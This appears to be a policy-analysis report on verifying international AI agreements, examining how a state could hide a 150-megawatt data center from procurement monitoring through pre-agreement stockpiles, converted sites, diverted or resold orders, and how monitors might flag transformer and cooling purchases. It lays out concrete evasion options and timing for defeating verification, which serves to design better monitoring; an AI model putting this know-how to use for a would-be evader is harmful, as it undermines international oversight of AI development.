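# Evading procurement monitoring of AI data centers through stockpiles, repurposed sites and diverted orders

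## How equipment purchases can point to a hidden data center

International agreements to limit the development of advanced AI would depend on each state being able to verify that the others comply. One of the harder parts of verification is finding data centers that a state has not reported. AI chips are small and easy to move, but to run they need much heavier equipment, such as transformers that lower the grid's voltage, switchgear that routes the power, and cooling plant that removes the heat. Procurement monitoring means watching orders, deliveries and supplier records for this equipment, but not for the chips, to find undeclared sites, which are facilities that hold AI chips and that their state has not reported under the agreement.

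### The agreements in question

Most proposals rest on a cap on training compute, a duty to declare chips, or both. The cap limits how much arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train a single model. The duty requires states to report every large cluster of AI chips and usually to let inspectors in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10^22, and confines any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip built for AI data centers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty would apply to quite small owners.

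Other drafts are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four set hard caps on training, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

No agreement of either kind was in force in early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a preprint from October, still describes such agreements as future ones. Procurement monitoring for AI therefore has no track record, and the practical experience comes from other fields, mainly nuclear arms control.

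The reference project, a fixed example that keeps the numbers comparable, is a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws about 150 megawatts. At the H100's rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster would pass the lowest of the four caps in about three hours and the highest in about four months. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so the true times might be two or three times longer.

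Estimates of the power needed differ because they count different equipment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the chips alone at about 70 megawatts and the whole cluster, including servers and network switches, at about 150. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates about 130 megawatts, based on the data sheet for a single Nvidia server, which leaves out the network between servers. All of these figures are for IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment uses, and cooling requires more. The power needed also falls as chips become more efficient. The same work puts the yearly gain in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times. At that rate, a builder using chips with two years of gains over the H100 would need only about 60 megawatts for the same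 capacity.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity reaches a site of this size over a transmission line, typically at more than 100,000 volts. A substation transformer lowers that to tens of thousands of volts for the whole site. Manufacturers often build these very large transformers to the customer's specification, so each order leaves a distinct record. But electric utilities buy most of them, and smelters, steelworks, chemical plants and large solar and wind farms buy them too. From an order alone, a monitor can infer only that someone is connecting a large load or a large generator.

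Switchgear consists of the breakers and controls that route power around a site and isolate faults. Every large electricity user needs it, from hospitals to railways, and data centers use similar versions.

Pad-mounted transformers then bring the power down to the few hundred volts that building equipment uses. Each is a standard steel cabinet on a concrete base, rated at a few megawatts at most. Shopping centers, schools, apartment blocks and warehouses use them too, so a monitor can't infer anything from the purchase of a single unit, though a very large batch for one customer might point to a data center.

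Backup power usually consists of batteries, which carry the load for seconds or minutes, and diesel generators, which then take over. Hospitals, banks, telephone companies and waterworks buy the same equipment. A training site can get by with less of it, because a developer can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy of the model. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to company figures cited by Teague and colleagues. The absence of a generator order is therefore weak evidence that a site is not a data center. From the backup system, distribution units feed the racks, and power supplies inside the servers convert the current for the chips.

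A site with its own power plant can operate without a transmission line, but it needs turbines or a reactor, along with the switchgear and transformers to connect them. Generating power on site therefore changes which equipment the builder buys more than it reduces the amount.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Air or a liquid loop carries it from the racks to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators, or to cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. In air-cooled facilities on land, cooling has historically taken some 25 to 40 percent of all the electricity used, by a figure that Teague and colleagues quote. How much a cooling order tells a monitor depends heavily on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten work this through:

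- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, a site needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This class of equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and few buildings of similar size have it.
- At 1,000, air-cooled chillers suffice, of the sort found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

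A purchase is informative when few firms can supply the item and few other customers want it. Underwater data centers, which Teague and colleagues examined as a possible way around a treaty, would require purchases of this kind. The builder needs pressure vessels, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. It also needs ships that can lay power cable, and there are perhaps 20 to 30 of these in the world. For a data center on land, tens of thousands of firms can do the concrete, steel and cooling work. The most informative equipment purchases for a land site are the substation transformer and the largest cooling plant, but they are much less informative than those for an underwater site.

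### How the monitoring would work

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the nuclear precedent, in which intelligence agencies watch trade in nuclear-relevant equipment through human sources, intercepted shipments and information from allied services. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also required the country to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related imports and obtain approval for them, mostly through a commission.

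Purchase records helped inspectors investigate a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Between 2002 and 2006, the Syrian atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can be used in radiation shielding. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The buyer also asked the supplier to stop deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed, and the IAEA later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. The records did not prove this, but inspectors could use them to confront Syria about a false statement and to identify when its demand for barite had ended.

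Monitors could use several kinds of records to look for hidden data centers. Manufacturers know who ordered a transformer, its rating and where it is to be delivered, and an agreement could require them to report orders above a given size. Customs data cover equipment that crosses a border but not what a state makes for its own use, which is a serious gap for a country with a large electrical industry, such as China. Public tenders can reveal some purchases, because utilities and state bodies in many countries must advertise large ones, and utilities often buy the substation equipment for new customers.

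The monitor would then estimate what equipment each declared data center, factory, power plant and grid upgrade requires, and set aside the orders that match. If an order matched no known site, the monitor would question the supplier and then the state. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to nearly any location the inspectors choose. Questions are useful even when the state lies. Baker notes that Syria and Iran sometimes gave the IAEA answers that the agency could disprove, and sometimes gave none.

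An AI agreement would oblige states to declare data centers, but smelters, solar farms and other buyers of transformers would have no duty to report. Until monitors have a fair account of these other buyers, an order that doesn't match a declared data center will usually have an ordinary explanation, such as a spare, a canceled project or a dealer's stock. Purchase data can produce leads, but someone else has to investigate them. In the nuclear field, that has largely meant national intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigation began mainly or entirely because of an intelligence tip.

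### A small place in existing proposals

The literature on verifying AI agreements often mentions the idea that equipment purchases can point to a hidden data center, but barely develops it. Baker gives it one line in an appendix, alongside satellites and challenge inspections, as a way to detect undeclared data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has two sentences on information from data-center suppliers, which it lists among 15 supplementary mechanisms it describes as either narrow in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has a short paragraph on customs data. It suggests looking for surges in imports of AI chips "or other critical components" far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, but does not name the other components.

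Other proposals consider electrical equipment only after it is installed. Scher and colleagues would collect sales records from makers of chips, servers and racks, but for electricity they propose looking for transmission lines and unusual power use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that information about a state's power infrastructure could reveal data centers missing from its list. They add that states consider this information strategically sensitive, which would also be true of a national register of large transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten's categories for the measures in their eight proposals include none for purchases of equipment other than chips and chipmaking machines.

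Baker and colleagues argue that verification should account for AI chips because the alternatives, including electricity, have so many other uses. This is a convincing argument against relying on electrical transformers to prove compliance, but less so against using them to generate leads, especially on chips already in circulation when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips may be unaccounted for, roughly ten times the number in the reference project, and tracking new production would not find them. Anyone who wants to run them in bulk still needs a building with power and cooling. Baker and colleagues also point out that evading a weak mechanism can expose a violator to a stronger one, for instance by involving more contractors who might talk.

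### The order, the destination and the use

An evader can try to defeat procurement monitoring by hiding the order, the destination or the use of the equipment. Hiding the order means that monitors never learn of the purchase, or see nothing remarkable in it. Hiding the destination means that they know of the purchase but believe the equipment went somewhere legitimate. Hiding the use means that they know about the equipment and the site but are mistaken about what happens there. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish undeclared clusters from undeclared uses of declared ones.

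| Evasion option | What the evader mainly hides | What stays in view |
|---|---|---|
| Buying before the agreement takes effect | The order, which predates any duty to report | Older supplier and customs records, where they survive |
| Converting crypto mines and industrial sites | The use; much of the heavy equipment is already in place | The site, its grid connection and its previous business |
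| Diversion: moving equipment from a declared project to an undeclared site | The destination | The order, and a declared site that ought to hold the equipment |
| Oversizing: building more capacity at a declared data center than its declared use needs | The use of the surplus | The order and the site |
| Spreading capacity over many small sites | The order, by making it look ordinary, and the destinations, by their number | The combined volume of standard purchases |

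These methods of evasion overlap. A developer who hides an order by buying equipment early must later hide where that equipment goes. A converted factory may need new cooling equipment, and that purchase is as visible as any other.

Procurement monitoring is weakest when the evader hides only what a data center is used for. If a state openly buys equipment for a declared data center and installs it there, the records are all consistent, and monitors need measurements from inside the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites an experiment in which a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables could distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, though some attempts to disguise the work defeated it. Inspectors would rarely get such close access, and the same signal is harder to detect at the meter for a whole facility.

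An evader can also combine these options. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one, so a cluster the size of the reference project might run partly on old stock and partly on spare capacity at declared sites, with neither part large enough to attract attention.

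## What a hidden 150-megawatt project would have to buy

The reference project of 100,000 H100-equivalents gives a rough estimate of how much equipment a hidden data center would need and what share of the market its orders would make up.

### The power the site needs

Teague and colleagues' estimate of 150 megawatts agrees with a separate calculation. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of real sites from satellite images, permits and chip counts. Its *Methodology* multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover the computing equipment outside the servers. Multiplying the 130 megawatts that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes from Nvidia's data sheet by this factor gives 148 megawatts.

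The site would also need power for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power if a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Google or Amazon) runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. The reference project would therefore need 180 to 210 megawatts.

Newer chips can raise or lower the power requirement. A builder who installs 100,000 denser chips might need 200 megawatts of IT power, the high end that Teague and colleagues give. A builder who only wants the same computing capacity needs less power. With chips three years newer than the H100, that builder would need about 37 megawatts instead of 150 if performance per watt keeps improving 1.6 times a year, and proportionally less of most equipment. But if an agreement successfully tracked all new chips, an evader would be left mainly with chips made before it began. Those chips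 don't become more efficient, so hidden sites would have to stay large.

### The equipment list

Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA). Multiplying by the power factor, assumed here to be 0.95, gives the useful power in megawatts. A 2.5 MVA pad-mounted transformer running at 80 percent of its rating therefore delivers 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.9 megawatts, so 150 megawatts of computing equipment would need about 79 of them. If the cooling plant also runs through pad-mounted units, the total rises to between 95 and 111, though large chillers can often take a higher voltage directly.

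The whole site would draw 210 megawatts, which at the same power factor requires about 221 MVA of substation transformer capacity. Two transformers of about 110 MVA each would carry the load with no spare capacity. Two of 225 MVA each, or four of 75 MVA each, could carry it with one out of service.

The smaller items can be estimated from an April 2026 forecast by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, as summarized by the American Public Power Association. It puts 2025 demand from US hyperscale data centers at 1,573 pad-mounted transformers, 786 units of medium-voltage switchgear, 1,966 power distribution units and 5,111 panel boards. The 2030 figures are all about six times higher, so the forecast probably scales up one standard design. With the same proportions, the reference project would need 40 to 55 units of switchgear.

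The heat to be removed is between the IT power and the total site power, and 165 megawatts is a reasonable middle value. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Omaha and estimated their combined capacity at about 210 megawatts, or 30 megawatts each. The reference project would need six towers of that size, along with chillers or heat exchangers. The builder could instead use 80 to 165 air-cooled chillers or dry coolers (large radiators with fans), with a capacity of 1 to 2 megawatts each.

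| Item | Quantity | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers | 2 to 4 | 75 to 225 MVA each, for a site drawing up to 210 megawatts |
| High-voltage breakers | 4 to 6 | One for each transformer and for each of two incoming lines |
| Pad-mounted transformers | 80 to 110 | 2.5 MVA each, 80 percent loaded, power factor 0.95 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 40 to 55 sets | One for every two pad-mounted transformers |
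| Power distribution units | 100 to 140 | Five for every four pad-mounted transformers |
| Cooling plant | 6 large towers, or 80 to 165 chillers or dry coolers | 165 megawatts of heat |
| Uninterruptible power supplies (battery backup) | Up to 100 | 1.5 megawatts each; zero if the builder accepts interruptions |
| Backup generators | Up to 70 | 3 megawatts each; few or none if the builder accepts interruptions |

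The ranges in the last two rows are wide because a hidden training site could do without most of its backup. Epoch AI notes that even at legitimate sites, backup capacity is sometimes far below peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

This equipment is cheap compared with the whole project. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the reference project would cost about $5.7 billion, including $3.9 billion for servers and network. The substation transformers might cost $5 million to $30 million, depending on where the builder buys them and how much reserve capacity they include. An evader can therefore afford to pay well over the market price, or to choose an inefficient design that attracts less attention, such as 150 ordinary chillers instead of six large towers.

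### Comparison with annual sales

Eighty pad-mounted transformers would be 5.1 percent of the 1,573 units in the hyperscale forecast for 2025 and 0.9 percent of the 9,395 units in the forecast for 2030. For 110 transformers, the shares would be 7 percent and 1.2 percent. The 2030 forecast is plausible as an annual total. At 1.9 megawatts each, 9,395 transformers would supply about 18 gigawatts, and Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers to add an average of 21 to 22 gigawatts a year between 2026 and 2030.

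That forecast assumes the AI boom continues. An agreement strict enough to need this kind of monitoring would probably reduce demand for new data centers, so a hidden order would stand out more than the 2030 figure implies.

The hyperscale segment is also too narrow a comparison, because a hidden buyer has no reason to look like a hyperscaler. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Distribution Transformer Demand* allows an estimate for all customers. The United States has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, the class that supplies homes and businesses, and 2.5 to 3 percent of them are added or replaced each year. About 1.1 percent are three-phase pad-mounted units of 1 to 5 MVA, the kind a data center needs. If these units are added or replaced at the same rate as the rest, the total is 16,500 to 26,400 a year.

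The true number may be higher. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives the US shortfall of each type of equipment both in units and as a percentage of supply. Together, these figures imply total demand of about 240,000 three-phase pad-mounted transformers of all sizes a year. In NREL's breakdown, one in six of these is in the large class, which would mean 40,000 a year. The reference project accounts for only 0.2 to 0.7 percent of US demand for large pad-mounted units, depending on the estimate.

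Customers other than data centers will still buy most power equipment. EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* cites a forecast that US demand for three-phase pad-mounted transformers will grow by 20 percent by 2030, while demand from hyperscale data centers grows sixfold. For power equipment as a whole, Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reports a forecast of $215 billion in US spending in 2030, of which data centers would account for $65 billion, or 30 percent.

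The project's substation transformers would be an even smaller share of their market by capacity. *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization* (Christoffersen, 2025) estimated world demand for transformers above 10 MVA at 2,672 gigavolt-amperes in 2025. The reference project would need between 225 and 450 MVA, or one part in 6,000 to 12,000. These transformers are easier to monitor because there are fewer of them. Even if every unit sold were 75 MVA, manufacturers would sell only about 36,000 a year. The real number of units that size or larger must be well below this, because much of the capacity goes into smaller or much larger transformers. By comparison, the United States alone may buy 36,000 large pad-mounted transformers a year.

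### China and the suppliers

China's transformer industry produced more than 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) of equipment in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026). Exports were 64.6 billion yuan, according to customs data cited in People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026). If the two figures cover the same products, nearly four-fifths of the output stayed in the country. The largest customer is the state, whose main grid company, State Grid, invested over 650 billion yuan in 2025, according to Zheng's *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (2026). The transformers for one hidden data center would be a negligible share of purchases on that scale, and the state would control both the buyer and many of the sellers.

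Zheng cites an International Energy Agency figure that puts China's share of world transformer production capacity at about 60 percent, while Christoffersen's count of individual plants implies a little under 30 percent. Part of the difference may be that Christoffersen counted only transformers above 10 MVA. Either way, a reporting system that did not include Chinese manufacturers would have a very large gap.

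Customs records could not fill this gap, because international trade met only about 13 percent of world demand for large transformers in 2023, according to Christoffersen. The United States is an exception. Imports were expected to cover about 80 percent of its demand for power transformers in 2025, according to Transformers Magazine's *US Faces 30 % transformer shortfall in 2025*. An agreement that relied on customs data would therefore expose American purchases much more than Chinese ones, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that unless Chinese factories also reported directly.

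The number of transformer suppliers is manageable but not small. Christoffersen identified 196 manufacturers of transformers above 10 MVA, with 324 plants in 51 countries. About 130 of them can build units above 100 MVA. The chip supply chain is far more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A monitor could station inspectors permanently at a handful of chip plants, but for transformers it would have to rely on manufacturers' reports and spot checks.

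Brokers complicate the reporting. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes Patrick Tarver, a broker who supplies transformers from factories in several countries. He argues that there is no real shortage and that buyers just never look beyond their usual manufacturers. The magazine could not confirm this. If he is even partly right, many capable factories sell through channels that large utilities hardly use, and a reporting duty would have to cover brokers too.

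The problem is greater for smaller transformers. The US market has 34 manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). Most utilities buy from them directly, but commercial and industrial customers go through distributors. A manufacturer may therefore know only that it shipped 80 units to a distributor.

Large backup generators seem to come from fewer companies. MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Generators Market* lists Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce, Rehlko and Mitsubishi as the leaders, but gives no market shares, so this is weak evidence of concentration.

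### How many false alarms to expect

When a monitor's check flags an order, the probability that the order belongs to a hidden data center depends on how rare such orders are and how well the check separates them from innocent ones. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds that an order is hidden, as estimated before the check, by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of hidden orders that the check flags divided by the share of innocent orders that it flags.

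Suppose that a large economy places 500 orders a year for substation transformers big enough for the reference project, and that a hidden site places one more. At 300 MVA per order, the 500 would make up about 6 percent of the world market, which is plausible for a large country. The monitor flags every order that matches no known site. Suppose that this flags 80 percent of hidden orders, since some will have a convincing cover story, and 10 percent of innocent ones, such as spares and orders for canceled projects. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so a flag raises the odds that an order is for a hidden site from 1:500 to about 1:63.

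Pad-mounted transformers are harder to check. Suppose innocent buyers order 20,000 large units a year, two at a time, for a total of 10,000 orders, and a hidden project buys its 80 units the same way. Because so many units are sold through distributors, suppose also that half of the innocent orders match no known site.

| | Substation transformers | Pad-mounted transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent orders a year | 500 | 10,000 |
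| Orders from the hidden project | 1 | 40 |
| Share of innocent orders flagged | 10% | 50% |
| Share of hidden orders flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent orders flagged | 50 | 5,000 |
| Hidden orders flagged, on average | 0.8 | 32 |
| Innocent orders investigated for each real one | 63 | 156 |

The flag rates and order sizes are guesses. Under these assumptions, pad-mounted transformers produce only two and a half times as many false alarms per real order, because the hidden project has to place many orders and any one of them could lead to the site. But the total workload is a hundred times larger. Fifty flagged orders a year is about one a week, which a small office could handle by calling suppliers and looking at satellite images. Five thousand a year is about 20 every working day, and the monitor would have to check all of them before it could say that there was no hidden project.

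Most years may well be like that. If a state attempts a hidden project of this size only once in ten years, the long-run averages rise to about 625 investigations of innocent orders for each order for a hidden project among substation transformers, and about 1,560 among pad-mounted units. A flagged order is then very weak evidence against a state, and inspectors who accused a state because of one would nearly always be wrong.

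The monitor could improve the odds by identifying more of the ordinary buyers. If only 2 percent of innocent substation orders went unmatched, it would investigate about 13 of them for each order from a hidden project, again assuming one such project a year. It could also check for other purchases at the same site. Suppose 70 percent of hidden sites, but only 5 percent of the innocent sites behind the flagged orders, also receive a large cooling plant that matches no known industrial customer. This second check would have a likelihood ratio of 14 and would reduce the false alarms for each hidden project from 63 to between four and five.

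In practice, the gain from combining purchases would be smaller, because the two checks aren't independent. A chemical plant missing from the monitor's list would have both unexplained transformers and unexplained cooling. The monitor also needs to know where each delivery went, and records that stop at a dealer or a contractor's yard don't show that.

Some sites would pass both checks but not be hidden AI projects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and a US government list of 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 megawatts. The equipment bought for sites like these matches what would be bought for an AI data center, so someone would have to find out what the computers are doing.

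### Which purchases are worth monitoring

Substation transformers are the best candidate for monitoring. Any site that takes its power from the transmission grid needs them, the orders are few enough to check one by one, and each manufacturer needs detailed specifications from the buyer. A reporting threshold of 100 MVA would cover about 130 manufacturers but would miss a site with four 75-MVA units. A threshold of 50 MVA would be safer, though it would also capture more innocent orders. High-voltage breakers go to the same sites, so their orders could be used to check the transformer reports.

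Large cooling towers and water-cooled chillers are worth including as the second clue, though they are less dependable than transformers because the builder can switch to smaller air-cooled units. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 19 percent of US commercial floor space is in buildings with central chillers, so a monitor would learn very little from individual orders for the smaller units.

Only bulk orders of pad-mounted transformers and medium-voltage switchgear justify a report. A batch of 80 large transformers is unusual today, since the whole US hyperscale segment bought the equivalent of only about 20 such batches in 2025. But the forecast for 2030 is 117 batches, and solar farms and utilities also buy in bulk. According to the Congressional Research Service, one US supply cooperative keeps about 10,000 transformers in stock. Reporting bulk orders would catch a careless builder, but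 others could avoid a report by spreading out their purchases, which would take more time and involve more people.

Orders for generators and battery systems mainly help monitors confirm a suspicion. A large order for an unexplained site would strengthen the case that it is a data center, but a builder who wants to stay hidden can leave most of this equipment out.

Baker and colleagues suggest using supplier records partly because data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. In the reference project, most of these are small items inside the building. Power distribution units, for example, go mainly to data centers, so an order for 100 of them is stronger evidence of a data center than an order for a transformer. But a builder can replace them with ordinary panel boards, which the US hyperscale segment alone buys by the thousand. Liquid-cooling equipment made for dense AI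 racks may be more useful to monitor, since it has few other uses and the newest chips are hard to run without it, though a cluster of older, air-cooled H100s would not need it.

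## Buying equipment before an agreement takes effect

A duty to report orders covers only orders placed after it begins. Governments usually take months or years to negotiate an agreement, and outsiders generally know that talks are under way. A state that intends to cheat therefore has time to buy the transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment for a hidden data center while the purchases are still legal and nobody is collecting records of them.

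### From the order to the installed equipment

The buyer of a substation transformer first specifies the voltages and rating it needs. The manufacturer prepares drawings, and the buyer approves them and pays a deposit. The manufacturer then assigns a production slot, builds the unit, tests it and files the results under a serial number. The transformer is so heavy that it has to travel by ship, special rail car or multi-axle road trailer. A stockpiler then stores it in a yard or warehouse. Installation, which may come years later, requires foundations, cabling, a grid connection and a series of tests before anyone switches on the power.

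| Stage | Traces | Timing if the state stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Contract, drawings, deposit | Before the agreement |
| Manufacture | Serial number, test results | Before, if the factory finishes in time |
| Delivery | Shipping and customs papers, heavy transport | Before, if the factory finishes in time |
| Storage | The equipment itself, upkeep, guards | Before and after |
| Installation | Construction work, grid connection, specialist technicians | After |
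| Operation | Power use, heat, staff, replacement parts | After |

A state that stockpiles equipment still leaves the first three groups of traces, but it leaves them before monitoring begins. Suppliers and customs offices may keep their records for years, and inspectors could search them later. The equipment also has to be somewhere when the agreement takes effect. If the agreement requires a baseline declaration of existing equipment, a state that omits its stockpile violates the agreement from the first day, even if it hasn't used any of the chips.

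With enough warning, a builder could buy the equipment and finish the whole site before the agreement starts. After that, the only new signs of the site would be its power use, heat, staff and upkeep. But finishing a site takes longer than just buying equipment, and commercial satellites would probably have photographed the work.

The chips for such a project would also have to be acquired before the agreement takes effect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip, monitors need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement starts, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. This reasoning does not extend to equipment, because a state could put chips it already holds into a new building years later, using transformers from its stockpile.

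### Lead times in late 2026

Whether a state can stockpile in time depends on how long each item takes to arrive. The most widely used figures come from a Wood Mackenzie survey of US lead times in the second quarter of 2025. Power transformers, the group that includes substation transformers, averaged 128 weeks. Generator step-up transformers, which a site needs only if it has its own power plant, averaged 143 weeks, though some summaries give 144. Switchgear averaged 44 weeks, and three-phase pad-mounted transformers averaged 46 weeks, up from 30 one quarter earlier.

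Articles from late 2026 still rely on this survey. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) repeats its figure of 128 weeks, and *Grid Supply Chain Security* (Climate Leadership Council, 2026) gives a nearly identical average of 2.5 years. There seems to be no newer public average for large transformers, only ranges. Ahead of a July 2026 tax deadline, Wood Mackenzie estimated lead times of two to four years for high-voltage transformers. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine also give four years as the upper end for high-capacity units.

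For other equipment, the evidence from 2026 is better. *Supply chain*, from the construction consultancy Linesight, gives current lead times for cooling plant, battery backup and generators in the Americas. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports the lead-time ranges that one national contractor, Terrapin Construction Group, has seen in its 2026 orders.

| Item | Average in mid-2025, weeks | Estimates from 2026, weeks |
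|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 | No separate figure |
| Power transformers, including substation units | 128 | 104 to 208 for high-voltage units |
| Large backup generators | No figure | 100 to 105 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 46 | 40 to 65 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 44 (all switchgear) | Low 30s to 40 (Linesight); 52 to 80 (Foley & Lardner) |
| Chillers and cooling towers | No figure | 26 to 40 |
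| Uninterruptible power supplies | No figure | Low 30s to 40 |

The two ranges for switchgear don't overlap. Terrapin's range comes from one company's projects, and Foley & Lardner note that it isn't a national survey. But McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* also reports waits of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America, so the longer figure can't be dismissed.

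These figures are mostly for the United States, where the shortage is unusually severe. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, which also covers Europe, gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. A state that controls its own transformer factories, as China largely does, could also have one project's order filled before others.

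### Working out the timing

Let *T* be the number of weeks from the start of talks until the agreement takes effect, *d* the number of weeks the state waits before ordering, and *L* the lead time in weeks. The equipment arrives *T − d − L* weeks before the agreement takes effect, and a negative result means it arrives afterwards. If the talks last 78 weeks, the agreement takes effect as soon as they end, and the state orders everything on the first day, the equipment arrives 78 − *L* weeks before the agreement takes effect.

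| Item | Lead time, weeks | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers and cooling towers | 40 | 38 weeks before |
| Switchgear | 44 | 34 weeks before |
| Pad-mounted transformers | 46 | 32 weeks before |
| Large backup generators | 105 | 27 weeks after |
| Substation transformers | 128 | 50 weeks after |
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 | 65 weeks after |

On these figures, the state could wait until week 34 of the talks to order its switchgear and still receive it in time. But it would have to order the substation transformers 50 weeks before the talks began, when it might not know that they would take place. This helps monitors, because the substation transformer is also the most useful item to watch.

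The result depends heavily on the shortage. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, transformer lead times were around 50 weeks in 2021. With that lead time, the transformers would arrive 28 weeks before the agreement takes effect. The largest units may always have been slower. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives 24 to 30 months as the normal wait for large power transformers before the boom, which would still put delivery 26 to 52 weeks after the agreement takes effect. The reference project could use four 75 MVA units, which are well below the largest made, so its lead time is probably between these two figures. Patrick Tarver, the broker quoted by POWER, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. If that is right, a state that got its drawings approved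 quickly would have its transformers about four months before the agreement takes effect.

It is also unclear whether the shortage will last. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, equal to about 7 percent of Christoffersen's estimate of world demand for large units. But demand is growing too. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) takes its 80 percent figure from the US supplier Hubbell.

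The length of the talks matters just as much, and 78 weeks is short. Many treaties take about that long just to go from signature to entry into force. The Montreal Protocol took 15 months, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, so a transformer ordered on the day of signature would have arrived before the treaty applied, even with a four-year wait for delivery. An agreement could close much of this gap by requiring parties to report orders from the day of signature, or even during the talks.

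Buyers can also pay to shorten the wait. Energy Central describes manufacturers asking customers with year-old orders to pay another 20 percent to keep their delivery dates, and large cloud companies agreeing. The reference project's builder could easily pay that much extra, because substation transformers are a small part of the project's cost.

### Open orders, reserved slots and resale

If the shortage persists and the talks are quick, many large transformers ordered before the agreement will still be in the factory when it takes effect. An agreement that covers only new orders would miss them. The agreement should therefore require manufacturers to report every large unit sold but not yet delivered, with its rating, buyer and destination. Manufacturers have this information at hand because they are still working on the orders, so it would be much easier to collect than records of equipment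 that left the factory years ago.

Pv magazine reports that firms are paying a premium to reserve factory production slots before they have settled on a site. The turbine maker GE Vernova expects to have at least 110 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and slot reservations by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web. A reservation may not include a delivery address or a final design, so a monitor who asked only about orders could overlook it. A reporting duty could cover reservations that exist when the agreement takes effect and require an update when the buyer names a site or transfers the slot.

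Resale is harder to monitor. A builder who orders too late can buy a unit that someone else ordered earlier, and the manufacturer's files would then show the first buyer, who may have had a genuine project. *Lead time delays for data centers*, a blog post by the equipment vendor Giga Energy, describes late buyers looking for other customers' canceled orders.

The agreement could enlarge this market. Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers to add 21 to 22 gigawatts a year until 2030. If developers order their substation transformers two and a half years ahead, the open orders at any time would serve roughly 50 gigawatts of data centers. A strict limit on AI development would lead developers to cancel many of those projects and try to sell the equipment. The reference project would need about 0.4 percent of this equipment. The 50-week delay in the timing example would then matter little, because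 the evader could buy finished transformers from these developers. Monitors could limit this by tracking the equipment of canceled projects until it reaches a new site, as they would track the chips.

### How well each item keeps

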